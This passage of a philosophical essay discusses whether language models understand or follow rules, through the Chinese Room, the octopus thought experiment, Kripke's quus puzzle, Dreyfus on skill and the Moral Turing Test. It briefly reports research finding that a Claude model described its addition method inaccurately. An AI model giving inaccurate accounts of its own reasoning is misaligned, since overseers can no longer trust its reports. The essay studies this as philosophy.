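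The findings concern particular prompts in a fairly small model from 2024, and the researchers say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute also does not reproduce the original model perfectly, so the experiments that altered the original are more convincing than the tracing alone. Those experiments show that at least some of the model's correct answers came from combining pieces of information. Nobody has traced a whole conversation this way, so we do not know how much success in the imitation game depends on such reasoning and how much on a well-learned manner of speaking.

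## The Chinese Room: following rules without understanding

Shieber's limit on storage rules out Block's lookup-table machine, but the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) raised an objection that applies to every program, whatever its size or method. His *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that a person could carry out a program for conversing in Chinese, well enough to convince native speakers, without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that this person lacks, so it would not understand Chinese either.

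### Inside the room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this view "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

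To test strong AI, Searle imagines doing the computer's work himself. He is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. Under one rule, for example, he might look for a certain pair of shapes in the second batch whenever it turns up in the third, then copy out a particular shape and pass it back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns "answers", and the English rules "the program".

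In time he follows the rules so quickly, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native Chinese speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the usual way. To them, the two sets of answers look equally good. He knows that the man in the English story did not eat his hamburger, but he doesn't know that the Chinese symbols tell a story at all. He isn't even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese.

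The man does understand the program's rules, because they are in his own language, and he reads and follows them as instructions. He therefore understands more than a computer, whose transistors change state without reading anything. But understanding the rules does not make him understand the conversation they produce. Similarly, the operator of Turing's chess-playing paper machine could follow its instructions without knowing how to play chess.

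### The argument in steps

In 1984 Searle reduced the argument to three premises and a conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives in roughly this form:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

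Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. The argument depends most on the third premise, which Searle supports with the thought experiment.

Searle's first premise, that programs are syntactic, is ambiguous because "program" can mean either a set of written instructions or a machine carrying them out. David Chalmers parodies the argument with a cake. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. This reasoning fails because someone who follows a recipe also uses flour and an oven. Likewise, a running computer is a physical object with causes and effects, not just syntax.

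Searle can reply that the man in the room really is running the program and there is still no understanding. But then his argument depends on the thought experiment, particularly on the step from "the man does not understand Chinese" to "nothing here understands Chinese".

### Whether the whole system understands

Searle's critics most often attack that step. Supporters of the systems reply agree that the man does not understand Chinese, but they hold that he is only one part of a system, along with the rule book, his notes and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system does understand it. Paul and Patricia Churchland accept that the room understands nothing, but they similarly argue that no single neuron understands English, although the whole brain does.

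Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger.

This answer assumes that if something in the man understood Chinese, he would understand it too. Copeland denies this. He argues that parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them ourselves. The philosopher David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, adds that the Chinese replies would not be about Searle. If someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply will depend on the program, not on Searle's height or breakfast. If the program also answered in Korean, the Korean replies might describe a third person, who denied knowing Chinese. Cole concludes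 that any understanding the program creates would belong to a mind other than Searle's, so we cannot rule it out by asking Searle.

A consistent character need not have a mind, however, since characters in novels can be consistent too. Searle objects that the only reason to suppose a second mind exists is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right that the systems reply does not prove that the system understands. But he set out to prove that running a program is never enough for understanding, so he has to show that the system does not understand, and finding the idea absurd does not show this. He also objects that digestion can be described as information processing, so by the same reasoning his stomach would understand things. This objection is weaker, because a stomach cannot hold a conversation as the room can.

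The story also makes the man's task seem much smaller than it would be. To produce one word or part of a word, the largest version of Llama 3.1 needs roughly two arithmetical operations for each of its 405 billion parameters. A man who did one operation a second without sleeping would take about 25,000 years. The Churchlands illustrate the danger of trusting our impressions here with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. The magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low for us to see, so the man sees no light and wrongly concludes that light cannot consist of such waves. Slowness may not prevent understanding, but it gives us a reason to doubt that we would recognise understanding if we looked into the room.

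### A robot, a brain and other people

Other critics agree that the room does not understand Chinese but think a different machine might. Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer in a body with a camera and limbs, so that it could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man more symbols. Some of the symbols the man passed out would move the robot's legs, but he would not know that, or that any of the symbols he received came from a camera. Searle adds that his opponents have already conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols.

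The concession matters for a test that consists entirely of typed messages. If understanding requires contact with the world, the judge needs to know whether the machine has had any. But Searle again infers that the robot doesn't understand because the man doesn't. Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that a man shuffling symbols might be the wrong kind of link between a robot's camera and its internal states, so his failure to understand does not show that every link would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

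Supporters of the brain-simulator reply imagine a program that reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle has the man open and close valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right Chinese answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. According to Searle, the network copies only the pattern of the firings and lacks the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

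Searle does not say which causal power the water pipes lack. Suppose surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. She would go on talking as before, but on Searle's view she might at some point stop meaning anything by it, and her friends could not tell when from anything she said. Searle points out that a computer simulation of digestion does not digest anything. But an artificial heart does pump blood, and it is unclear whether understanding is more like digestion, which depends on particular chemicals, or more like pumping, which many materials can do. The question remains open because there is no agreed theory of how brains produce understanding.

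According to the other-minds reply, we should accept behaviour as evidence of understanding in a computer, just as we do in other people. Turing answered Jefferson in much the same way. Searle responds that his question is what we attribute to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argues that understanding must be something more than behaviour, since a program can produce the behaviour without understanding. The distinction is fair, but it relies on the thought experiment having already succeeded. Understanding in Searle's sense may also make no difference to anything a creature does. Cole objects that, if so, natural selection could not have favoured it, because selection works only on differences in behaviour.

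### What the argument would show about the test

If Searle's argument is sound, passing the Turing Test is not sufficient for understanding, because the man in the room passes in both English and Chinese but understands only English. The argument would refute the behaviourist reading of the test, as Block's machine does, but without requiring a lookup table larger than the universe.

Searle denies only that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program. He regards the brain as a machine and accepts that people might build another one with the same causal powers, perhaps using different chemistry. So even if his argument succeeds, it would not show that machines cannot understand. It also would not show that a particular machine that has passed the Turing test does not understand, unless we also knew that the machine had nothing relevant besides its program.

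Searle accepts behaviour as evidence of understanding, up to a point. If a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it, he thinks it would be rational to believe that it understood. But he thinks we would change our minds once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. On the evidential reading of the test, Searle and the test's defenders disagree about whether knowledge of the program cancels the evidence from conversation.

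Most philosophers agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 67 per cent held this view and 18 per cent said the room does understand, according to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021). These figures do not measure support for his conclusion about computers, because the Churchlands and many supporters of the robot reply agree with him about the room but still think another kind of computer could understand.

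### A language model in the room

Schank's team wrote its information about restaurants by hand, so correct answers about hamburgers came fairly directly from people who had eaten in restaurants. Nobody wrote such rules for a language model. Its programmers wrote only rules for arithmetic, and they did not need to know the answers or even the language. If Searle ran a language model by hand, he would turn the Chinese symbols into numbers, do arithmetic for thousands of years, and turn the result back into symbols.

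Searle claims that no formal rules are enough for understanding, whoever wrote them and however they work, so for him it makes no difference that a language model learns its rules from text. But it does rule out an easy explanation for the model's good answers, which a critic could give for Schank's programs, that the programmers had done the understanding in advance. A critic can still say that the people who wrote the training text did the understanding, but they never saw the question the model is answering, so the model must at least select and combine what they wrote.

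Asking the model whether it understands does not help to establish whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT wrote that it understood English words and explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". It later agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. One would expect both answers from a program trained on text that includes decades of debate about the Chinese Room.

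### The octopus and the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the language researchers Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) shifted the argument from running a program to learning from text. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes very good at predicting how each person will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself. It manages small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help. Bender and Koller call this a weak form of the Turing Test, because the islander has no reason to suspect she is talking to anything but a person.

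They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form, such as a string of letters, and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Text contains only the forms, so they conclude that a system that learns from text alone cannot learn the relation, however much text it is given. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this reasoning back to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 compared a system of symbols defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

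The octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of what language models can do. Current models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they have learned from millions of writers, many of whom mention both, while the octopus learned from only two. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice does not prove that the adviser knows what a bear is. This reply is consistent, but it makes their claim much harder to test, because the failure that made the story persuasive no longer occurs.

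The claim in *Climbing towards NLU* is limited to language models, which the paper defines as systems trained only to predict strings of text. Today's chatbots fall outside this definition because developers also train them on ratings and automatic checks, and often on images. A person who rates a reply usually judges whether it did what the questioner wanted, so the model gets some information about intentions. The paper's argument about training on text alone does not settle whether this is enough for the model to learn meaning.

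### Whether a model's words mean anything

The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye have since defended a stronger conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. Suppose Sita thinks an animal is stuck in her window and says "A bat is stuck in the window", but the object is a cricket bat. Most people would call her statement false, even though "bat" is the right word for what is there. What she meant by the word therefore depends on what she had in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language, since any string of letters could mean something different in another language or dialect, as "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada.

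On this account, speakers don't have to be aware of these intentions. A person has implicit beliefs about words if she has internal representations that correspond systematically to things, and an implicit intention if such a representation explains what she says. The argument is that language models have neither, because a model encodes "bat" as the same numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket, learns only which pieces of text tend to follow others, and has no memories of New York to consult when someone asks for directions there.

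The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. A language model then repeatedly adjusts the numbers for each word based on the words before it, so "bat" after "cricket" soon has a different encoding from "bat" after "vampire". The Anthropic experiment with Dallas and Austin is a more serious problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because the model's activity for Texas looks very much like an internal representation that explains the model's output. They could answer that the activity corresponds to the *word* "Texas" and its neighbours in text, not to the place. The dispute would then be about what would make the model's organised internal states concern the world, rather than whether it has such states.

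Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words can refer to things because the model picks them up from people who use them to refer. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, the Italian mathematician. Her word refers to him because she picked it up from people who already used it that way. On this view, Bender and Koller were wrong to treat the training text as mere form, because its words already have a history of meaningful use.

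Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" from other people and gives it to his pet aardvark. When he uses the name for his pet, he isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but they think it must be very slight, since few speakers could describe it, and they see no clear argument that a model cannot have it. Kripke's example shows that picking up a word from others is not enough, but it doesn't show that a model is like the aardvark's owner, because he gave the name a new use, whereas a model is trained to continue the old one.

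Performance alone will not decide between these positions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews studies in which models solve tasks that researchers once thought required humanlike cognition, and others in which models fail in revealing ways. Sceptics like Searle can accept every success, because the man in the room succeeds as well. But it has become harder to defend scepticism by pointing to what happens inside the system. Searle could say that the Chinese symbols connected with nothing in the man except more symbols and rules, whereas researchers can now find states in a model that represent Texas and play some of the roles of a belief about it. The best remaining objection is that these states lack the right connection to Texas itself, and its strength depends on theories of meaning that philosophers have not agreed on.

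### Moral questions in the room

Suppose the people outside ask about right and wrong. One message, in Chinese, describes a woman who promised to look after a neighbour's dog and then left it without water for two days. The man consults his rules and passes out symbols that mean this was cruel and she broke her promise. The people outside find the judgement sensible. The man does not know that the message was about a dog or that he has condemned anyone, and he would have passed out the same symbols even if he were cruel himself.

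The replies to Searle apply here too, but moral words are harder to connect to the world than "hamburger". A robot with a camera could see the thirsty dog, but to recognise the promise it would have to know what the woman said, that her neighbour relied on it and what she then owed him. A supporter of the robot reply would probably want the machine to take part in such dealings, not just observe them.

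Mandelkern and Linzen's argument also does not show that a language model understands moral rules. If they are right, "cruel" has its ordinary meaning in a model's reply, and the reply can be true. But Lucy refers to Peano without knowing anything about him. Similarly, someone could call an action "unfair" because everyone else does, without knowing what is unfair about it. That person uses the word with its ordinary meaning but has not grasped the rule behind it. Grasping the rule would require seeing its purpose and recognising exceptions.

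Another question is who has made the judgement. In one of Cole's examples, the man's symbols control a giant robot, which smashes much of Tokyo while he works through his notebooks. Cole says that the man is not guilty because he is not the agent who did it, and takes this as evidence that the robot's actions belong to someone else. Searle would instead conclude that the man is innocent because he did not know what he was doing, and that there is nobody else in the room to blame.

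## Whether conduct can be written down as rules

Searle gave the man in his room a complete rule book for conversing in Chinese. Many people doubt that anyone could write such a book for human conduct, and some conclude from this that people are not machines. Turing calls this "the argument from informality of behaviour" and lists it eighth among the nine objections he considers. He also doubts that such a book could be written, but he rejects the conclusion that people are not machines.

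### Red and green together

A driver may have a rule to stop at red lights and go at green ones, but a fault could make both appear at once. She may decide that stopping is safest. Turing adds that this decision may well cause further difficulty later, as it would if the fault lasted all day. He agrees that it appears impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality, even those involving traffic lights.

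The objection continues as follows. If each of us had a definite set of rules of conduct for regulating our lives, we would be no better than machines. There are no such rules, so we cannot be machines. Turing finds the fallacy glaring. By the same reasoning a cat is not an animal, because it would be an animal if it were a dog, and it isn't a dog. Living by a complete set of rules may be one way of being a machine without being the only way. (Turing calls the mistake an "undistributed middle", but most logicians would now call it denying the antecedent.)

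Turing suspects that the argument seems convincing because people confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". These laws hold whether or not the person knows about them. Replacing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour makes the argument valid, because every machine obeys some laws of behaviour, so anything that obeyed none would not be a machine. But the objector then has to show that no complete laws of human behaviour exist. We can only look for them by scientific observation, and Turing knows of no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough.

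Turing supports this with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to predict the reply to an untried number from these replies. At two seconds each, an observer could try fewer than two in every million sixteen-figure numbers in a thousand years, which Turing treats as a reasonable time. The program shows how a machine could follow a short list of exact instructions while an observer found no pattern in what it did. The challenge is not a proof, since a good codebreaker might find a shortcut.

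### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and early critic of research on artificial intelligence, raised the lack of rules as an objection to the programs of his time. Many psychologists then hoped to explain behaviour by finding the instructions people follow in carrying out a task. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus tries to write the instructions for telling a square from a circle. One could tell people to count the sides, and to identify a side by taking random points and checking whether they lie on the shortest line between its ends. But people looking at a square do not see points, so they would need further instructions for finding them. Dreyfus asks why we should believe that they find and count the points unconsciously, and why the instructions should stop there rather than earlier or later. He doubts that we could give any instructions for distinguishing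 red from blue.

Dreyfus traces the psychologists' assumption to Plato. On his reading, Plato held that any sensible action has a rational structure, that a philosopher can state this structure as a theory, and that the person acting follows the theory without being aware of it. Plato had in mind people who prove theorems and people who act morally. Dreyfus objects that a theory can help us understand what someone has achieved without explaining how she did it. He accepts that the brain is a physical object and that a computer could in principle simulate the physical laws governing the brain. But those laws concern energy and chemistry, and are not rules that the person applies. Dreyfus and Turing therefore agree that a person's behaviour can be lawful without the person following rules.

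In "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain" (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later suggested that common sense is know-how, meaning knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years learns to recognise typical examples and to respond to them. When researchers tried to write down what she knows, the rules either required more common sense to understand or were formulas too complex to be in a child's mind. The brothers think our understanding of the social world may be similar.

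Skilled people probably don't follow explicit rules, but they may follow unconscious ones. English speakers say "a big red barn" and not "a red big barn", and few of them could explain why. They may have an unconscious rule about the order of adjectives, or only a feel for thousands of phrases they have heard, and we can't tell which by asking them.

### Machines that learn

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) traced artificial intelligence to Turing's suggestion that a computer "programmed with rules and facts" might behave intelligently. This leaves out Turing's other suggestion, to teach a machine as one teaches a child. Turing did not think that rewards and punishments alone would be enough, because each one conveys very little. A child who had to discover the words of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would "probably feel very sore indeed".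 Turing would therefore use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, and then teach it mostly through that language.

In a more elaborate design, the machine starts with a system of logic. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said this. It combines this with another recorded fact, that everything the teacher says is true, and concludes that it should do its homework now. Turing would build the machine so that it automatically acts on any order it classes as well established.

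Turing argues that a machine can learn even though its rules of operation, which should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, never change. Learning changes only rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which are valid for a time. He mentions the Constitution of the United States as a parallel, presumably because Congress can change many laws while the Constitution stays the same. Similarly, training changes the numbers in a language model but not the arithmetic done with them.

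Learning answers part of Dreyfus's criticism, because nobody has to write down common sense for a machine that can acquire it from examples. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted this about neural networks, the family of learning programs that includes language models, but they saw a remaining difficulty in how a network generalises. Its designer wants it to treat new inputs of the same type in the same way, but the examples do not settle what counts as the same type. If the network gives an unexpected answer, we could equally say that it has failed to generalise or that it was using a different definition of the type all along. The brothers compare this to intelligence-test questions about the next number in a sequence. These always have more than one possible answer, but most people share a sense of which answer is reasonable.

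They thought that a network might need human needs, emotions and a humanlike body to share this sense. Language models are evidence against that, since they have no bodies but usually continue a sequence or a story much as we would. The models learned to do so from people who already had a sense of what is reasonable. But however often a model's continuations have matched ours, it might have learned a type that differs from ours in some untested case.

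### A rule for applying the rule

Ludwig Wittgenstein had raised the same difficulty about people in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When we protest, he says he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he took the instruction as we would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". We could give him a second rule that explains how to apply the first, but he might take that in an unexpected way too, and we would then need a third.

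Rules of conduct lead to the same regress. If a driver asks what counts as stopping at a red light, we could say that the wheels must not turn. She could then ask for how long, or whether rolling back an inch matters. If she needed a further rule for every rule, she could never begin to follow any of them. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises the paradox by saying that if following a rule were only a matter of interpretation, any action would agree with the rule under some interpretation. Wittgenstein looked for the answer in training, custom and agreement with other people. On this view, the driver eventually brakes as she learned to, without needing a further rule.

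### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned this into a more exact puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, and many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein would have accepted it. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quus:

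*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57,

*x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise.

Your past answers fit both plus and quus. Both functions give 50 for 20 and 30, and 111 for 55 and 56. For 68 and 57, however, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. The sceptic says that if you want to use the word as you did before, you should answer 5.

Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild", but he asks which fact about you makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows you complete knowledge of your own mind and past behaviour. You might say that you learned a general method, such as combining two heaps of marbles and counting them. But you have counted only a limited number of marbles, so the sceptic can ask whether by "count" you meant something that gives different results from counting for larger heaps.

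No finite test of behaviour can exclude every function of this kind. If all the numbers in a test are below *N*, a version of quus that differs from addition only from *N* onwards will give the right answer to every question. A test with larger numbers can exclude that version, but infinitely many others with higher thresholds remain. The same is true of a child's arithmetic exam, so anyone who says that a machine cannot add because its answers also fit quus must say the same about herself.

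Tests can still tell us a lot. Suppose a machine computes the original quus and we ask it to add two numbers picked at random from those below a million. It will answer correctly only about three times in a billion, so a single question will almost certainly expose it. Random questions are likely to miss only differences that are very rare or lie outside the range we sampled. Teachers accept that much uncertainty about their pupils, and we can accept it about machines. Kripke's sceptic is instead asking what fact about a pupil or machine makes it true that they are adding.

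### Dispositions and shared practice

A common answer is that you were disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. One difficulty is that some numbers are so long you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although we could never get it there. Paul Boghossian objects that it would be the same glass there, whereas you would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With that brain you could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not mean you have the potential to be world champion.

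Mistakes are a more serious problem for this answer. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 and 19 make 28. If her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", 28 is the right answer for the function she means, and she has not made a mistake. But a rule concerns what she should say, which may differ from what she is disposed to say. The same is true of machines, for which Turing distinguished two kinds of error. An "error of functioning" is a fault that makes a machine behave differently from its design. An "error of conclusion" can occur only if the machine's output has a meaning, as when it prints a false equation. A language model that writes 28 may have no error of functioning, and its answer is wrong only because of what "19 + 19" means.

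David Lewis suggested that adding is a more natural thing to mean than quadding, because an adder does the same thing with large numbers as with small ones. Critics reply that we know what we mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. That may be right about our own words, but Lewis's suggestion describes well how we judge other people and machines, where we do compare hypotheses and prefer the simpler one.

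Kripke's own answer is that we say Jones means addition because his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and his mistakes are not bizarre, rather than because we have found some fact about him. We would probably treat 28 for 19 + 19 as a slip, but not 5 for 68 + 57. Judging people this way is useful because it helps us decide, for instance, which grocers we can rely on when we ask for five apples. But a community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask what the whole community means. Boghossian and others add that Kripke cannot both deny that there are facts about following rules and rely on our following a rule about when to say that Jones means addition.

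The philosopher John McDowell thinks the sceptic is wrong to assume that we have to interpret a rule before we can follow it. On his view, someone trained in a practice can apply its rules directly. This stops the regress, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who hold this view still have to explain what it is for a rule to guide someone. There is no agreed theory of what it is to understand a rule. In practice, we say that people understand a rule when they apply it to new cases as others do and can recognise a mistake when someone points it out.

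### Whether a language model follows rules

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses the community view to deny that machines follow rules. It argues that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Language models take part in such a practice to some extent. People rate their replies during training, users tell them when they are wrong, and the models also correct users. Defenders of the argument would have to explain what more a participant needs, and why training a child provides it when training a model does not.

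*Machines of Meaning* (2024) treats rules as models of consistencies in behaviour, whereas the usual view treats them as the source of behaviour. This fits language models, which learned from behaviour rather than from a list of rules. But it makes it harder to say what a mistake is. An accurate model of how people drive would include drivers who run red lights on empty roads at night, but we say they break the rule, not that the rule has an exception for them.

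Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to the tests researchers use. They argue that a model's training text, like your past sums, is a finite record that fits many rules, and that high marks on a fixed set of test questions only make the record longer. They therefore gave ten openly available models a rule for adding two numbers one digit at a time from the right, and asked for every intermediate step as well as the sum. The best-performing model, Qwen3-32B, gave the right sum for 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, but only 24 of those sums came with a correct sequence of steps. The correct sums were therefore poor evidence that the model had used the rule. Anthropic's researchers had similarly found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by a different method from the one it described.

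With 35-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B's success rate fell to 39 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean that it was following a different rule, such as quus. A person who follows the same rule throughout but slips on one digit in fifty will get about 90 per cent of five-digit sums right and about 49 per cent of 35-digit sums. Qwen3-32B did somewhat worse than this. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fell from 82 per cent to zero, whereas a steady rate of slips would have left it with about 25 per cent. Its result looks more like that of a method that stops working beyond a certain length.

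The team also tested whether models could take a rule from one problem and use it in another. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each. The model had to express this as (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d* and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps some back and sells the rest. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 92 and 90 per cent when they only had to solve the second problem, and 87 and 72 per cent when they had to find the formula and apply it. With much larger numbers, Qwen3-32B scored 43.5 per cent.

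Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not fully learned to form general rules and apply them. The models were fairly small and could not use a calculator or write a program, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems. The tests are also finite, so by their own argument even a perfect score would not have shown that a model had grasped addition. Asking for the steps is still better than asking only for the answer, because it rules out some of the other ways a model could have reached the answer.

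### No vehicles in the park

Unlike rules of conduct, addition has no exceptions, so someone can grasp it without asking what it is for. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that general words have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, in which the wording does not determine the judge's decision. The American lawyer Lon Fuller replied that even the settled cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant for memorials.

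These cases differ from quus because sensible people can disagree about bicycles, whereas nobody sincerely thinks that 68 + 57 is 5. Adding more rules helps only for a time. If the council exempts ambulances, a driver may use one to take a short cut to lunch. If it then limits the exemption to emergencies, someone has to decide whether a sprained ankle counts. To apply the rule well, one has to know its purpose, such as keeping the park safe and quiet, and judge how much that purpose matters in the case at hand.

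McDowell made a stronger claim about morality in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He argued that however carefully someone writes down what virtue requires, applying the code mechanically will in some cases strike her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because the code never fully captured her view. Suppose her code says that one should be honest with friends about their work, and a friend asks her what she thought of the eulogy he has just read, badly, at his father's funeral. A kind person sees what matters here without working through a list of exceptions. McDowell denies that moral judgement without a code would be arbitrary. He uses Wittgenstein's number series to argue that even in mathematics, continuing a series correctly depends on a shared sense of what counts as the same, not on a formula that applies itself.

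Utilitarians would say that they do have a complete code, which is to do whatever produces the most well-being. On their view, honesty and promise-keeping are rules of thumb, which naturally have exceptions. McDowell could reply that although this principle is easy to write down, applying it takes moral judgement about what counts as well-being and whose well-being is at stake in a particular case.

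### Loading ethics into a machine

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, consider what a robot would need to do to obey the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. First, it would have to recognise human beings, even when someone is trying to deceive it with a dummy. It would also have to foresee the consequences of its actions. If only immediate effects counted, a killer robot could avoid responsibility by arranging for its victim to die a week later. Finally, it would have to decide which consequences are bad. A robot looking after a child must compare the pleasure of a game with the pleasure of a sweet, and also consider health and education. A programmer would have to combine these into one number, using weights that Génova and his colleagues consider rather arbitrary.

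They take these difficulties to show that ethics is more than following a code of conduct. They prefer virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that asks what a good person is like, because it is hard to turn into rules or calculations. They therefore think ethics is well beyond what programming and computing can achieve.

The first part of this is persuasive, and it agrees with McDowell and with Turing's remarks about traffic lights. But the conclusion about computing repeats the mistake that Turing found in the argument from informality. Even if nobody can write a complete set of rules of conduct, a machine that executes program rules might learn to judge cases well, as language models learned to write English without a complete written grammar. People also have trouble foreseeing consequences and comparing different goods, so these difficulties alone do not show that a machine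 must do worse.

Génova and colleagues have a better objection to machines that learn ethics by imitation. Their example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asks people whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. *A Lesson From AI* (Wright, 2022), which summarizes an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reports that the experiment collected answers from 233 countries and territories. A car that copied the most common answers would also copy the majority's prejudices. Wright warns against treating ethics as "a neatly packaged set of rules" to put into a machine, but a set of popular opinions would have faults too.

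Kripke's appeal to the community therefore has a more limited use in ethics. If a person or a machine calls the same things "cruel" as we do, we have reason to think it means what we mean by the word, but our agreement does not make us right about what is cruel. Slave owners who taught their children not to be cruel knew what the word meant, but many failed to apply it to how they treated their slaves.

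## The Moral Turing Test

The Moral Turing Test limits Turing's game to questions about morality. If judges cannot tell the machine's answers from a person's, the machine counts as a moral agent, meaning something that can act rightly or wrongly and not merely cause good or harm. The test lets researchers check whether a machine's moral judgements agree with people's, but agreement does not make a judgement right. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the test in 2000 in "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", which also criticises it and suggests two replacements.

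In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen recalls that the idea came from a list of problems in artificial intelligence that philosophers might help with. One was how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen had worked mostly on animal minds, so he asked Varner, an ethicist, to write the paper with him. Allen's interest was practical, since machines were already approving card payments and allocating hospital resources, and most had no way to take into account the harm they might do.

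A Moral Turing Test does not require anyone to settle first what morality demands. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about why lying is wrong, and sometimes about whether it is, but a judge does not have to take sides to notice an answer that no person would give.

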